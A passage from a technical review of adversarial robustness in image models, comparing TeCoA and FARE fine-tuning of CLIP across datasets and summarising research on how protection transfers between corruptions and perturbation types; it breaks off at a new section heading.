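In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder to compare them with a model they had trained under attack from the start. The fine-tuned models seem to be the ones Schlarmann and colleagues released, since most clean scores on datasets both groups tested agree to within half a point. The table gives clean accuracy and the change in points from the base model. The last two rows show how often the model ranks a correct match first on COCO, a dataset of captioned pictures.

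| Test | Base model | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (matched) | 75.5 | 80.1 (+4.6) | 74.5 (−1.0) | 74.9 (−0.6) | 70.8 (−4.7) |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8 | 70.5 (+0.7) | 67.3 (−2.5) | 64.1 (−5.7) | 62.2 (−7.6) |
| ImageNet Sketch | 59.6 | 58.4 (−1.2) | 59.7 (+0.1) | 54.2 (−5.4) | 56.7 (−2.9) |
| ImageNet-R | 87.8 | 80.1 (−7.7) | 85.5 (−2.3) | 74.4 (−13.4) | 80.2 (−7.6) |
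| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 47.6 (−21.3) | 53.4 (−15.5) | 39.6 (−29.3) | 43.9 (−25.0) |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 32.5 (−38.3) | 40.6 (−30.2) | 19.8 (−51.0) | 23.7 (−47.1) |
| COCO, picture to caption | 56.4 | 40.3 (−16.1) | 53.6 (−2.8) | 32.9 (−23.5) | 45.9 (−10.5) |
| COCO, caption to picture | 36.5 | 32.9 (−3.6) | 38.6 (+2.1) | 27.8 (−8.7) | 34.2 (−2.3) |

With the smaller perturbation budget, TeCoA is more accurate than the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images, although it trained only on perturbed ones. TeCoA learned from ImageNet's labels, which the original CLIP never used. FARE trained on the same images without the labels, and its accuracy fell by a point. Little of TeCoA's gain carries over even to ImageNetV2, the variant closest to ImageNet.

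The largest losses are on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, whose classes largely or partly overlap with ImageNet's, so sharing classes with ImageNet does not prevent a large loss. The drop on ImageNet-A may look worse than it is, because OpenAI's CLIP does unusually well on that dataset. It scores 70.8%, while OpenCLIP's model of the same size scores 46.5%, although the two score within three points of each other on ImageNet. Still, both fine-tuned models also score below OpenCLIP's model on ImageNet-A.

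On COCO, TeCoA loses far more accuracy at finding the caption for a picture than at finding the picture for a caption. FARE with the smaller budget is slightly better than the base model at finding the picture, one of the few clear gains outside ImageNet.

Doubling the budget to 4/255 lowers every score in the table and eliminates TeCoA's gain on ImageNet. The larger budget is meant to protect against stronger attacks. Under perturbations of up to 4/255, it raises TeCoA's accuracy from 35.7% to 42.5% on ImageNet, but only from 2.1% to 3.0% on ImageNet-A, where it also lowers clean accuracy by 12.7 points.

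Schlarmann and colleagues tested the four models on 13 datasets besides ImageNet, most of them with quite different classes. With the smaller budget, average clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 60.0% for TeCoA and 67.0% for FARE. With the larger budget, it fell to 54.2% and 61.1%, respectively. FARE's advantage is clear on cars, where the base model scores 77.9%, TeCoA 50.1% and FARE 70.5% (both at 2/255), and is about as large on flowers. It disappears on EuroSAT's satellite images, where accuracy drops from 62.6% to 26.1% for TeCoA and 25.4% for FARE. Fine-tuning apparently did not preserve the original encoder's vectors for images so unlike those in ImageNet.

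Training with the larger budget didn't reliably improve protection on these datasets either. When the attacker could change pixels by up to 2/255, TeCoA's average fell from 43.6% with the smaller training budget to 42.3% with the larger one. Against the stronger attack, it rose from 27.0% to 31.9%. FARE's average rose from 43.1% to 45.9% against the weaker attack and from 20.5% to 32.4% against the stronger one.

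### Fourteen datasets on the smaller model

These results all come from one set of models, which Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained for *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. They retrained TeCoA and FARE on ImageNet, using the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, a budget of 1/255 and a two-step search. The table shows the base model's clean accuracy, the change in points under each defence, and the defended models' accuracy under AutoAttack with the same budget. The base model scores below 0.5% under this attack on every dataset, so the last two columns roughly equal the gains in accuracy under attack.

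| Dataset | Base model, clean | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 83.83 | −28.04 | −7.59 | 25.25 | 15.13 |
| Stanford Cars | 52.13 | −18.01 | −3.45 | 11.83 | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 57.18 | −17.07 | −1.97 | 17.95 | 9.02 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 85.05 | −14.45 | −4.56 | 35.39 | 20.01 |
| Flowers-102 | 65.62 | −13.99 | −3.68 | 28.90 | 14.98 |
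| EuroSAT | 38.32 | −11.35 | −9.58 | 13.11 | 5.55 |
| Country211 (where a photo was taken) | 15.26 | −7.12 | −2.80 | 2.60 | 0.58 |
| DTD (textures) | 40.11 | −6.81 | 0.00 | 20.85 | 15.27 |
| Aircraft | 20.16 | −6.72 | −1.47 | 4.50 | 1.08 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.87 | −5.58 | −0.12 | 28.63 | 13.55 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.04 | −5.28 | −0.07 | 58.21 | 43.65 |
| Oxford Pets | 87.27 | −5.26 | +0.19 | 59.96 | 36.39 |
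| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 96.41 | −4.93 | −1.27 | 74.86 | 58.89 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 86.19 | −4.88 | +0.23 | 68.34 | 53.53 |
| Average | 62.03 | −10.68 | −2.58 | 32.17 | 20.97 |

TeCoA lowers clean accuracy on all 14 datasets, by about 5 points on STL-10 and Caltech-101 and by 28 on Food-101. Some of the smaller drops are still large relative to the base model's accuracy. On Country211, where the model guesses the country from a photograph, accuracy falls by 7 points, nearly half of what the base model scored.

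Accuracy under attack also rises on all 14 datasets, but the gain ranges from 2.6 points on Country211 to 74.9 on STL-10. Low clean accuracy only partly explains the smaller gains. TeCoA keeps more than four fifths of its clean accuracy under attack on STL-10 and Caltech-101, but only about a third on cars, aircraft and Country211. Datasets of everyday objects and animals do best on both measures, losing little clean accuracy and gaining strong protection.

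The share of pictures that must carry an attack of this strength before TeCoA improves overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the dataset. It is about 6% on STL-10, 53% on Food-101 and 73% on Country211. With accuracy averaged across the datasets, TeCoA breaks even at 25% and FARE at 11%, and FARE is the better of the two until about 42% of the pictures are attacked.

FARE also keeps more clean accuracy than TeCoA in other experiments, but the amount of protection it loses varies. With the same encoder and training budget, Schlarmann and colleagues measured nearly equal accuracy under attack, 38.0% for FARE and 38.2% for TeCoA, averaged over their 13 other datasets. Zhang and colleagues found 30.9% for FARE and 31.3% for TeCoA over 15 datasets after tuning on ImageNet, but 17.9% and 26.0% after tuning on Tiny-ImageNet. They used a two-step search in both experiments, so that alone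 can't explain why FARE sometimes does so much worse.

FARE also has an advantage on clean pictures when models are fine-tuned on CC3M, a collection of web pictures with captions, instead of ImageNet. In a comparison in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), FARE had the higher clean accuracy on nearly every test after this tuning.

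### Experiments in which ImageNet accuracy falls

Tuning on ImageNet does not always raise accuracy there and lower it elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues tuned TeCoA on ImageNet as a comparison for their own method, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 15 points. Accuracy rose on one other dataset under TeCoA and on four under FARE. The table shows these datasets, along with ImageNet and Food-101. Its last column gives the clean accuracy that Xing and colleagues measured for original CLIP with the same type of encoder.

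| Dataset | CLIP fine-tuned on clean ImageNet | TeCoA | FARE | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (matched) | 67.4 | 52.4 | 54.9 | 59.8 |
| Food-101 | 73.8 | 56.3 | 70.2 | 83.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 42.8 | 34.2 | 47.3 | 52.1 |
| Flowers-102 | 56.2 | 48.5 | 57.6 | 65.6 |
| Aircraft | 15.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 20.2 |
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 41.5 | 43.8 | 47.3 | – |

Most of the disagreement comes from which CLIP model the defences are compared with. As in their Tiny-ImageNet experiment, Zhang and colleagues use one already fine-tuned on clean images. Measured against the original CLIP, FARE's gains on cars, flowers and aircraft become losses of 4 to 8 points. Comparing the two papers is reasonable because both groups use the prompt "This is a photo of a" followed by the class name. Their separately trained TeCoA models also score almost the same, with 56.3% and 55.8% on Food-101 and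 34.2% and 34.1% on Stanford Cars, but TeCoA's loss on Food-101 is 17.5 points in one paper and 28.0 in the other.

On ImageNet, however, changing the base model removes only half of the fall. TeCoA still scores about 7 points less than the original CLIP, whereas the larger TeCoA model gained 4.6. The two experiments differ in encoder size and budget, but the training recipe is a better explanation. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two TeCoA models with the same ViT-B/32 encoder and budget of 1/255. Mao and colleagues had trained one for ten passes over ImageNet, with a two-step search and the SGD optimiser. Schlarmann and colleagues trained the other for two passes, with a ten-step search and the AdamW optimiser.

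| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.2 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 0.3 |
| TeCoA, older recipe | 54.6 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 38.2 |
| TeCoA, newer recipe | 70.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 38.2 |
| FARE, newer recipe | 62.1 | 32.9 | 60.5 | 38.0 |

TeCoA loses 7.6 points on ImageNet or gains 8.1, depending only on the recipe. Zhang and colleagues used SGD and a two-step search, as in the older recipe, but trained for a single pass. Their loss of about 7 points is close to the older model's. The smaller budget can't explain the loss, because smaller budgets generally do less damage to clean accuracy. The optimiser, the number of steps and the number of passes all changed at once, and nobody has separated their effects.

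The newer recipe raises attacked accuracy by 17.4 points on ImageNet but does not change the average for the other datasets. Clean accuracy rises by 15.7 points on ImageNet and by 2.8 on the others. Comparing the two recipes on ImageNet alone would therefore greatly overstate the benefit for other images, such as food or satellite pictures. The newer recipe is still better overall, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses it for its own TeCoA models.

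A higher learning rate, which makes each weight update larger, can improve ImageNet results while worsening results on other datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues tried two rates for FARE on ViT-B/32 with a budget of 4/255. The higher rate raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points on clean images and by 4.6 points under attacks of up to 2/255. But it lowered average clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4% and did not improve their accuracy under attack, so they chose the lower rate.

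This choice was sensible, but it let the 13 "other" datasets slightly influence how the defence was tuned. It may also have favoured FARE over TeCoA slightly, because the researchers compared the rates only for FARE and then used the result for both. They had so few settings to choose from that this advantage is unlikely to explain a 7-point gap.

The choice of tuning data also affects clean accuracy on other datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained TeCoA on Tiny-ImageNet as well as ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. They made ten passes over it and one over ImageNet, so the encoder processed a similar number of pictures in both cases. Clean accuracy was higher after tuning on full ImageNet for 13 of the 14 datasets they tested after both runs. On Food-101 it was 56.3%, compared with 33.6% after tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, and the average was 53.6%,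 compared with 43.3%. Full ImageNet has more classes and sharper pictures, and we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped.

### Scores that are no better than guessing

In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, TeCoA improved accuracy on only one dataset, PCAM, where the task is to detect whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. PCAM has two classes of equal size, so random guessing gives 50%. The fine-tuned base model scored 41.5% and TeCoA 43.8%, both below chance. Reversing every answer of the base model would give about 59%. TeCoA's higher score is therefore closer to guessing, and is no evidence that it recognises tumours any better.

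PCAM can distort averages too. In Schlarmann and colleagues' results, FARE trained with the larger budget scores 50.0% on clean PCAM samples and 50.2% under either strength of attack. A model that gave the same answer to every sample would produce such figures, and no attack could lower them. In the average, these scores still count as excellent protection. Under attacks of up to 4/255, FARE averages 32.4% over the 13 datasets and TeCoA averages 31.9%. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%.

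### Models that use CLIP to describe pictures

CLIP's image encoder is also part of larger systems such as LLaVA, in which a language model answers questions about a picture or writes a caption for it. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with the fine-tuned ones without changing the language model. At the smaller budget, accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1% to 24.1% with TeCoA and to 31.9% with FARE. LLaVA's score on a test of identifying which objects a picture contains also fell, from 84.5 to 75.9 with TeCoA and to 80.8 with FARE.

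Wang and colleagues found the same order with the larger budget. Accuracy on the questions about text fell from 37.0% to 19.5% with TeCoA and to 26.2% with FARE.

TeCoA is at a disadvantage in LLaVA because its loss depends only on the direction of the image vector, so the length can change freely during training. The length doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it does affect LLaVA's language model. FARE's loss constrains both direction and length, but only for the class token, whereas LLaVA uses the patch vectors from an earlier layer. FARE's objective therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work in LLaVA, though experiments show that it works fairly well.

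Both methods are very good at stopping an attacker from dictating LLaVA's exact words. Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbations meant to make it produce one of six messages, such as advice to sell one's stocks, and tried each message on 25 pictures. At 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original CLIP and none succeeded with either fine-tuned encoder. Getting correct answers under attack is much harder. On the questions about text, LLaVA's accuracy under perturbations of the same size was 12.1% with TeCoA and 14.7% with FARE.

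## Does training against one kind of image damage protect against others?

In the experiments with adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, accuracy fell when the pictures or the classes changed, but it can also fall when only the kind of damage changes. Training against one kind of damage usually protects against kinds that alter an image in a similar way. It may not help against others, and the model handles some of them worse than before. In one experiment, training with random noise raised accuracy by 29 points on another type of noise but lowered it by 25 points on pictures with altered contrast.

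### Coarse and fine detail

The best-known explanation uses the frequencies in an image. Any image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions. Wide stripes, or low frequencies, make up broad areas of light and colour, such as a bright sky above a dark field, while narrow stripes, or high frequencies, make up edges, fur and grain. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern.

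In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) took the Fourier transform of the difference between each damaged image and its original. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but natural images are strongest at low ones, so noise mainly obscures fine detail, which is high-frequency. Many blurs also do mostly high-frequency damage because they remove or change fine detail. Fog and changes in contrast mainly affect broad areas of the image, which are low-frequency.

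They trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. One had standard training, one was trained on pictures with Gaussian noise (a random amount added to each pixel), and one had adversarial training. They also trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, on ImageNet with and without noise. The table shows the standard models' accuracy and the change, in points, after each other kind of training. Corruption scores are averages over five severity levels.

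| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, standard | Noise training | Adversarial training | ImageNet, standard | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26 | −2.57 | −9.01 | 76.23 | −1.98 |
| Shot noise | 67.73 | +24.60 | +15.02 | 42.94 | +25.26 |
| Impulse noise | 54.28 | +28.80 | +14.53 | 42.10 | +25.75 |
| Glass blur | 56.77 | +23.69 | +23.40 | 41.87 | +10.30 |
| Defocus blur | 84.56 | −0.85 | −1.01 | 50.23 | +2.71 |
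| Zoom blur | 80.46 | +1.17 | +2.33 | 36.63 | −0.10 |
| JPEG compression | 80.09 | +10.69 | +5.32 | 66.30 | +3.67 |
| Fog | 89.97 | −18.03 | −17.34 | 57.15 | −9.79 |
| Contrast | 82.25 | −25.22 | −5.25 | 44.49 | −8.71 |
| Average of all corruptions tested | 77.28 | +5.64 | +3.67 | 50.92 | +6.49 |

The averages rise in every case, which obscures the losses on fog and contrast. Noise training helps a great deal with other kinds of noise and with glass blur, but hardly at all with defocus and zoom blur.

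Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 9 points, which explains part of its loss on damaged ones. On pictures with contrast damage, the adversarially trained model keeps 88% of its clean accuracy, slightly more than the standard model's 85%. On pictures with added fog, it keeps 83%, against 93% for the standard model, so lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain that loss. Yin and colleagues quote an earlier experiment that found a much larger effect at the most severe contrast level, where adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

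### Testing one frequency at a time

Yin and colleagues suggested that both kinds of training teach a model to ignore fine detail and depend more on the broad areas, which fog and contrast changes then disturb. To check this, they drew a "Fourier heat map" for each model:

1. Pick one frequency and direction, and make the striped pattern U that contains only that frequency, scaled to a length of 1.
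2. Add it to a test image X at a fixed strength v, with a random sign r of +1 or −1, separately in each colour channel. The altered image is X + r·v·U.
3. Do this for many images (1,000 for CIFAR-10) and record how often the model is wrong.
4. Colour one point on a map according to that error rate, and repeat for all the other frequencies, with the lowest in the centre.

The standard CIFAR-10 model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies, but both models did slightly worse than the standard one at the very lowest frequencies. On images with random noise limited to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard model had less than half the error rate of the other two.

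A second test filtered the input to an ImageNet model. Removing fine detail raised its accuracy on glass blur from 41.9% to 60.0% but lowered its accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 40.3%. Removing only the very lowest frequencies instead lowered accuracy on glass blur to 34.6% and raised it on fog to 64.6%. This is good evidence that the frequencies a model relies on affect which corruptions it can withstand, because this model had not been trained on noise or perturbations.

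### Fog that didn't behave as expected

Frequency alone does not explain whether training against one kind of image damage protects against another. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on "fog noise", random low-frequency noise with the same strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on actual fog fell at all five severity levels, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe, although the model became better at withstanding low-frequency stripes.

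They suspect an asymmetry in natural images. A model can learn to ignore fine detail and still recognise most things, but it can't ignore the broad areas, which hold most of the information. A simpler difference is that fog noise covers a picture in random blotches and fog doesn't, so the two can look quite different even when they match in frequency.

Training on a more realistic kind of low-frequency damage works better. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) fine-tuned a small network on ImageNet-100 pictures with altered contrast. The network became more accurate on fog, frost and brightness, and its error on clean pictures stayed at 11.8%. It also improved on some kinds of noise, which would not be expected from the frequency account, and got worse on blur. Frequency is therefore a useful guide to the effects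 of training on noise, but a poor guide when the training uses low-frequency damage.

### Measuring transfer between two corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured transfer directly, without assuming anything about frequency. They define a model's robustness to corruption c as R_c, its accuracy on pictures with c divided by its clean accuracy. To compare two corruptions, they train one model on each and a standard model on neither. The overlapping score is

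O = max{0, ½ · [gain in R₂ from training on 1 / gain in R₂ from training on 2 + gain in R₁ from training on 2 / gain in R₁ from training on 1]}

Suppose that training on blur raises robustness to blur by 0.40, and training on noise raises it by 0.20. The second term is then 0.5, because noise training gives half the benefit of blur training. If blur training also gives half the benefit of noise training against noise, the score is 0.5. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 when neither kind of training helps with the other.

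They calculated the score for every pair of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C using two network designs, and the results were very similar. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially, as expected from the frequency account, because they all damage texture.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found less transfer. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on corrupted ImageNet pictures and concluded that, with some exceptions, each model was robust only to the corruptions it had trained on. The table shows some of these models. The last column is an average over 38 corruptions, including those used in training.

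| Corruption in training | ImageNet, clean | Average under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.14 | 42.13 |
| Gaussian noise | 72.97 | 45.56 |
| Brightness | 75.28 | 43.90 |
| Contrast | 72.00 | 40.85 |
| Fog | 71.76 | 37.90 |
| Motion blur | 67.46 | 38.71 |
| Defocus blur | 31.90 | 18.18 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG together | 72.72 | 51.80 |

Taori and colleagues tested 13 models, each trained on a single corruption. All 13 lost clean accuracy, and eight had lower average accuracy under corruption than the standard model, even though the average includes the corruption they were trained on. Noise was the most useful single corruption to train on.

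The training recipe probably made these results worse than necessary. The researchers sampled a corruption and a severity for each training picture and apparently left none clean. The model trained on defocus blur could then hardly classify sharp photographs. Laugros and colleagues, by contrast, corrupted only half of each training batch.

### Many small changes or a few large ones

Transfer between deliberate attacks is also a problem, because attackers can work within different kinds of limit. The perturbations discussed so far had an ℓ∞ limit, which restricts how much each pixel value can change but not how many values change. An ℓ1 limit instead restricts the total size of all the changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change in a few pixels.

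In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 limit on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values. Their ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows every value to change by up to four steps of 1/255, for a total of 12,288 steps. Their ℓ1 limit of 2000/255 allows only 2,000 steps in total, but these can be concentrated in a few places, which is enough to change seven values from their minimum to their maximum.

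They also proved that, for one simple task, no classifier can withstand both kinds of attack. The label is +1 or −1, and the classifier sees two kinds of evidence:

- One strong feature equals the label most of the time.
- Many weak features each lean very slightly towards the label. With 10,000 of them, each might average +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with a random spread of 1. Their sum then averages +200 or −200 with a spread of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

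A classifier that uses the strong feature is safe from an attacker who can change every feature by 0.04, because such a change can't turn +1 into −1. But an attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse that feature. A classifier that uses the sum of the weak features resists the second attacker, because a total budget of 2 barely moves a sum of 200, but the first attacker can subtract 0.04 from each weak feature and take the average sum from +200 to −200. Combining the strong and weak features doesn't solve the problem. Every possible classifier, by the theorem, has an error rate of at least one half when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

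There is more evidence from real pictures, where the conflict was milder in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments. A CIFAR-10 model trained against the ℓ∞ attack scored 71.0% under that attack but only about 19% under the ℓ1 attack. Protection transferred much better in the other direction: a model trained against ℓ1 scored 66.2% under ℓ1 and 53.4% under ℓ∞.

They then trained a model against both attacks by computing the two perturbations for each picture and using whichever raised the loss more. Against an attacker who also chose the worse of the two for each picture, this model scored 61.1%, compared with 16.4% for the ℓ∞ model and 53.1% for the ℓ1 model. Without any conflict between the attacks, a single model could have reached 66.2%, about 5 points higher. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

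A model that resists two attacks separately may fail more often when an attacker combines them. A model trained against both ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations and shifts was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one type of attack, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

Some apparent transfer was false. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, models trained against several limits appeared to resist ℓ1 attacks and ℓ2 attacks (which limit the sum of squared changes) because they had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Small changes to a black pixel then had no effect on the error, so the usual attacks, which use that effect to choose a direction, missed larger changes that would have worked. Attacks that don't need a direction reduced accuracy to about 50%.

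### Training on many kinds of damage

The clearest evidence that training against some corruptions can protect against others comes from a leave-one-out test by Yin and colleagues. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a CIFAR-10 model on all the other corruptions they could run and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than the standard model's on 12 of the 13. It rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise, from 56.8% to 85.0% on glass blur and from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast. It fell only on brightness, by 0.9 points.

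These figures need careful interpretation because most of the corruptions closely resembled others in the training set. For example, a model trained without impulse noise was still trained on shot noise and speckle noise. The gain on fog, which resembles fewer of the other corruptions, was only 0.6 points, but that is far better than the 18-point loss from training on Gaussian noise alone.

AutoAugment, a mix of image transformations chosen to improve accuracy on clean images, gives similar results without using the test corruptions. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, since both are in the test, and it still raised accuracy on 14 of 15 corruptions for CIFAR-10 and 11 of 12 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 65.3% on fog, from 44.5% to 56.6% on contrast, and from 76.2% to 77.3% on clean images. It fell only on zoom blur, by 2.7 points.

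Saikia and colleagues compared several later methods on ResNet-50. AugMix blends randomly modified copies of a picture, while DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through image-processing networks with altered weights. The corruption score in the table is the error on ImageNet-C as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, a much older network, so a lower score is better.

| Training | Error on clean ImageNet | Corruption score |
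|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| Two models with different specialities | 22.7 | 47.9 |

Training on speckle noise, which is not one of the 15 test corruptions, improved the score by 8.4 and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. Adversarial training made both results much worse. For the last row, Saikia and colleagues made two versions of a model with both kinds of augmentation, one specialising in noise and blur and the other in contrast, and averaged their predictions. A pair of models without these specialities scored 51.9, so only part of the improvement comes from having two models.

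The benefit extended to real bad weather. Average error on photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms was 23.5% with standard training, 16.4% with AugMix and DeepAugment, and 14.5% with the two specialists.

The protection did not extend to every corruption, however. Laugros and colleagues looked for corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C and found two. "Border" covers the edges of a picture with a single shade, and "obstruction" does the same to a random square. They tested four ResNet-50s that do well on ImageNet-C, including one trained partly on pictures in artistic styles and one trained with ANT, a method that makes its training noise as harmful as possible. The scores are again errors relative to AlexNet's.

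| Training | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other ImageNet-C corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Artistic styles | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four defences beat the standard model on both groups of ImageNet-C corruptions, but three did worse than it on the two new corruptions, border and obstruction. ANT, which trains only with noise, gained 21 on noise, blur and pixelation and 5 on the rest, so careful noise training can help against other kinds of damage. DeepAugment had the best results on ImageNet-C and the worst on the new corruptions. Laugros and colleagues point out that researchers used ImageNet-C as their reference when designing AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment, which would favour methods that suit its mix of damage.

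### From artificial damage to new photographs

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models to find out whether resistance to artificial damage also helps with new, unaltered photographs. They first had to account for overall accuracy, because a better model tends to do better on every test. A defence may seem to help on new photographs merely because the model using it is more accurate.

For 78 standard models, they plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on ImageNetV2. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line gives β(x), the accuracy on ImageNetV2 that one would expect from a model with accuracy x on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model f is the difference between its actual and its expected accuracy:

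ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the new test set − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet)

For example, NoisyStudent, a large model, scores 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts a score of 79.7% on ImageNetV2, but the model scores 80.8%, so its effective robustness is about 1.1 points.

A defence can have positive effective robustness and still make a model less accurate on the same test. On a test that takes the worst result from a series of similar video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without adversarial training. They lost less accuracy between the two tests than expected, but only because they started from a much lower level. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the difference in accuracy from the base model, which they call relative robustness.

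Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with resistance to corruptions (0.24) and hardly at all with resistance to adversarial perturbations (−0.05). A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, about 16 points more than a standard ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.08 points.

The connection was stronger on some other test sets. The same ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on the artworks in ImageNet-R. On two datasets of single video frames, the correlations with corruption resistance were 0.61 and 0.52. Only training on much more data gave effective robustness on several kinds of new photographs, though not reliably. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2.

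### Recent models

These experiments date from 2019 to 2021, and most used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 alone. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, ran a similar test on a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. They fine-tuned copies of this model on 10,000 pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to between 72.5% and 75.3%, with the largest gain from the strongest blur. The blur-trained models' accuracy on noisy pictures changed little or not at all, and the noise-trained models did no better on blurred pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed.

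Gao and colleagues describe this as a lack of transfer between low-frequency and high-frequency damage, because they class blur as low-frequency. By Yin and colleagues' measure, blur mainly removes high frequencies, so noise training should have helped with it, as it did with some blurs in the older networks. The new result is therefore evidence against the frequency account, at least for this kind of model. The evidence is weak because the fine-tuning was brief and a test on 1,000 pictures could easily miss a change of a point or two. Gao and colleagues did not test fog or contrast, where the older models suffered their largest losses.

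For models trained on pictures from the web, ImageNet-C may no longer measure transfer. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of web pictures used to train such models, and easily found examples resembling the noise, blur, weather and digital damage in ImageNet-C. A model like CLIP can do well on these corruptions because it has already trained on them.

Li and colleagues therefore built LAION-C, a test with six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One replaces each tile of a picture with another photograph of similar colour, and another redraws the picture as bent vertical lines. The test has 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", and five levels of each distortion. Among 58 models, those that did almost equally well on ImageNet-C often differed widely on LAION-C. Across 40 models, the rankings on the two tests had a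 Kendall correlation of 0.66, so in roughly five out of six pairs of models, the one that did better on one test also did better on the other. Some of this agreement may come from general accuracy, because this comparison, unlike effective robustness, doesn't remove it.

The best models did surprisingly well on the unfamiliar distortions. In a laboratory experiment with 19 people, they roughly matched the best participants on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, perhaps partly by using the background. People still recognised objects better than every model when the vertical lines were most severe.

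Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on ImageNet pictures with all six distortions. The table gives accuracy for four of the distortions, averaged over the five levels.

| Test pictures | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other photographs | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Shifted strips and colours | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2 | 97.8 |
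| Clean | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Li and colleagues trained a model on the LAION-C distortions to check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to be recognisable. Because the model trained on all six distortions at once, we can't tell from its gains whether learning one helps with another. Training on five and testing on the sixth would answer that, but they ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, since the distortions would then become familiar to models.

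## Why does tuning on one dataset change results on others?

Tuning minimises a loss computed only on the tuning data, so it doesn't penalise worse results on other data. The model uses the same weights for every image, so a change that helps on ImageNet also affects its answers on food, cars and satellite images. Part of the damage comes from the defence and part from fine-tuning of any kind. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but have tested only some of them by removing the suspected cause.

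### What one training step does to another dataset

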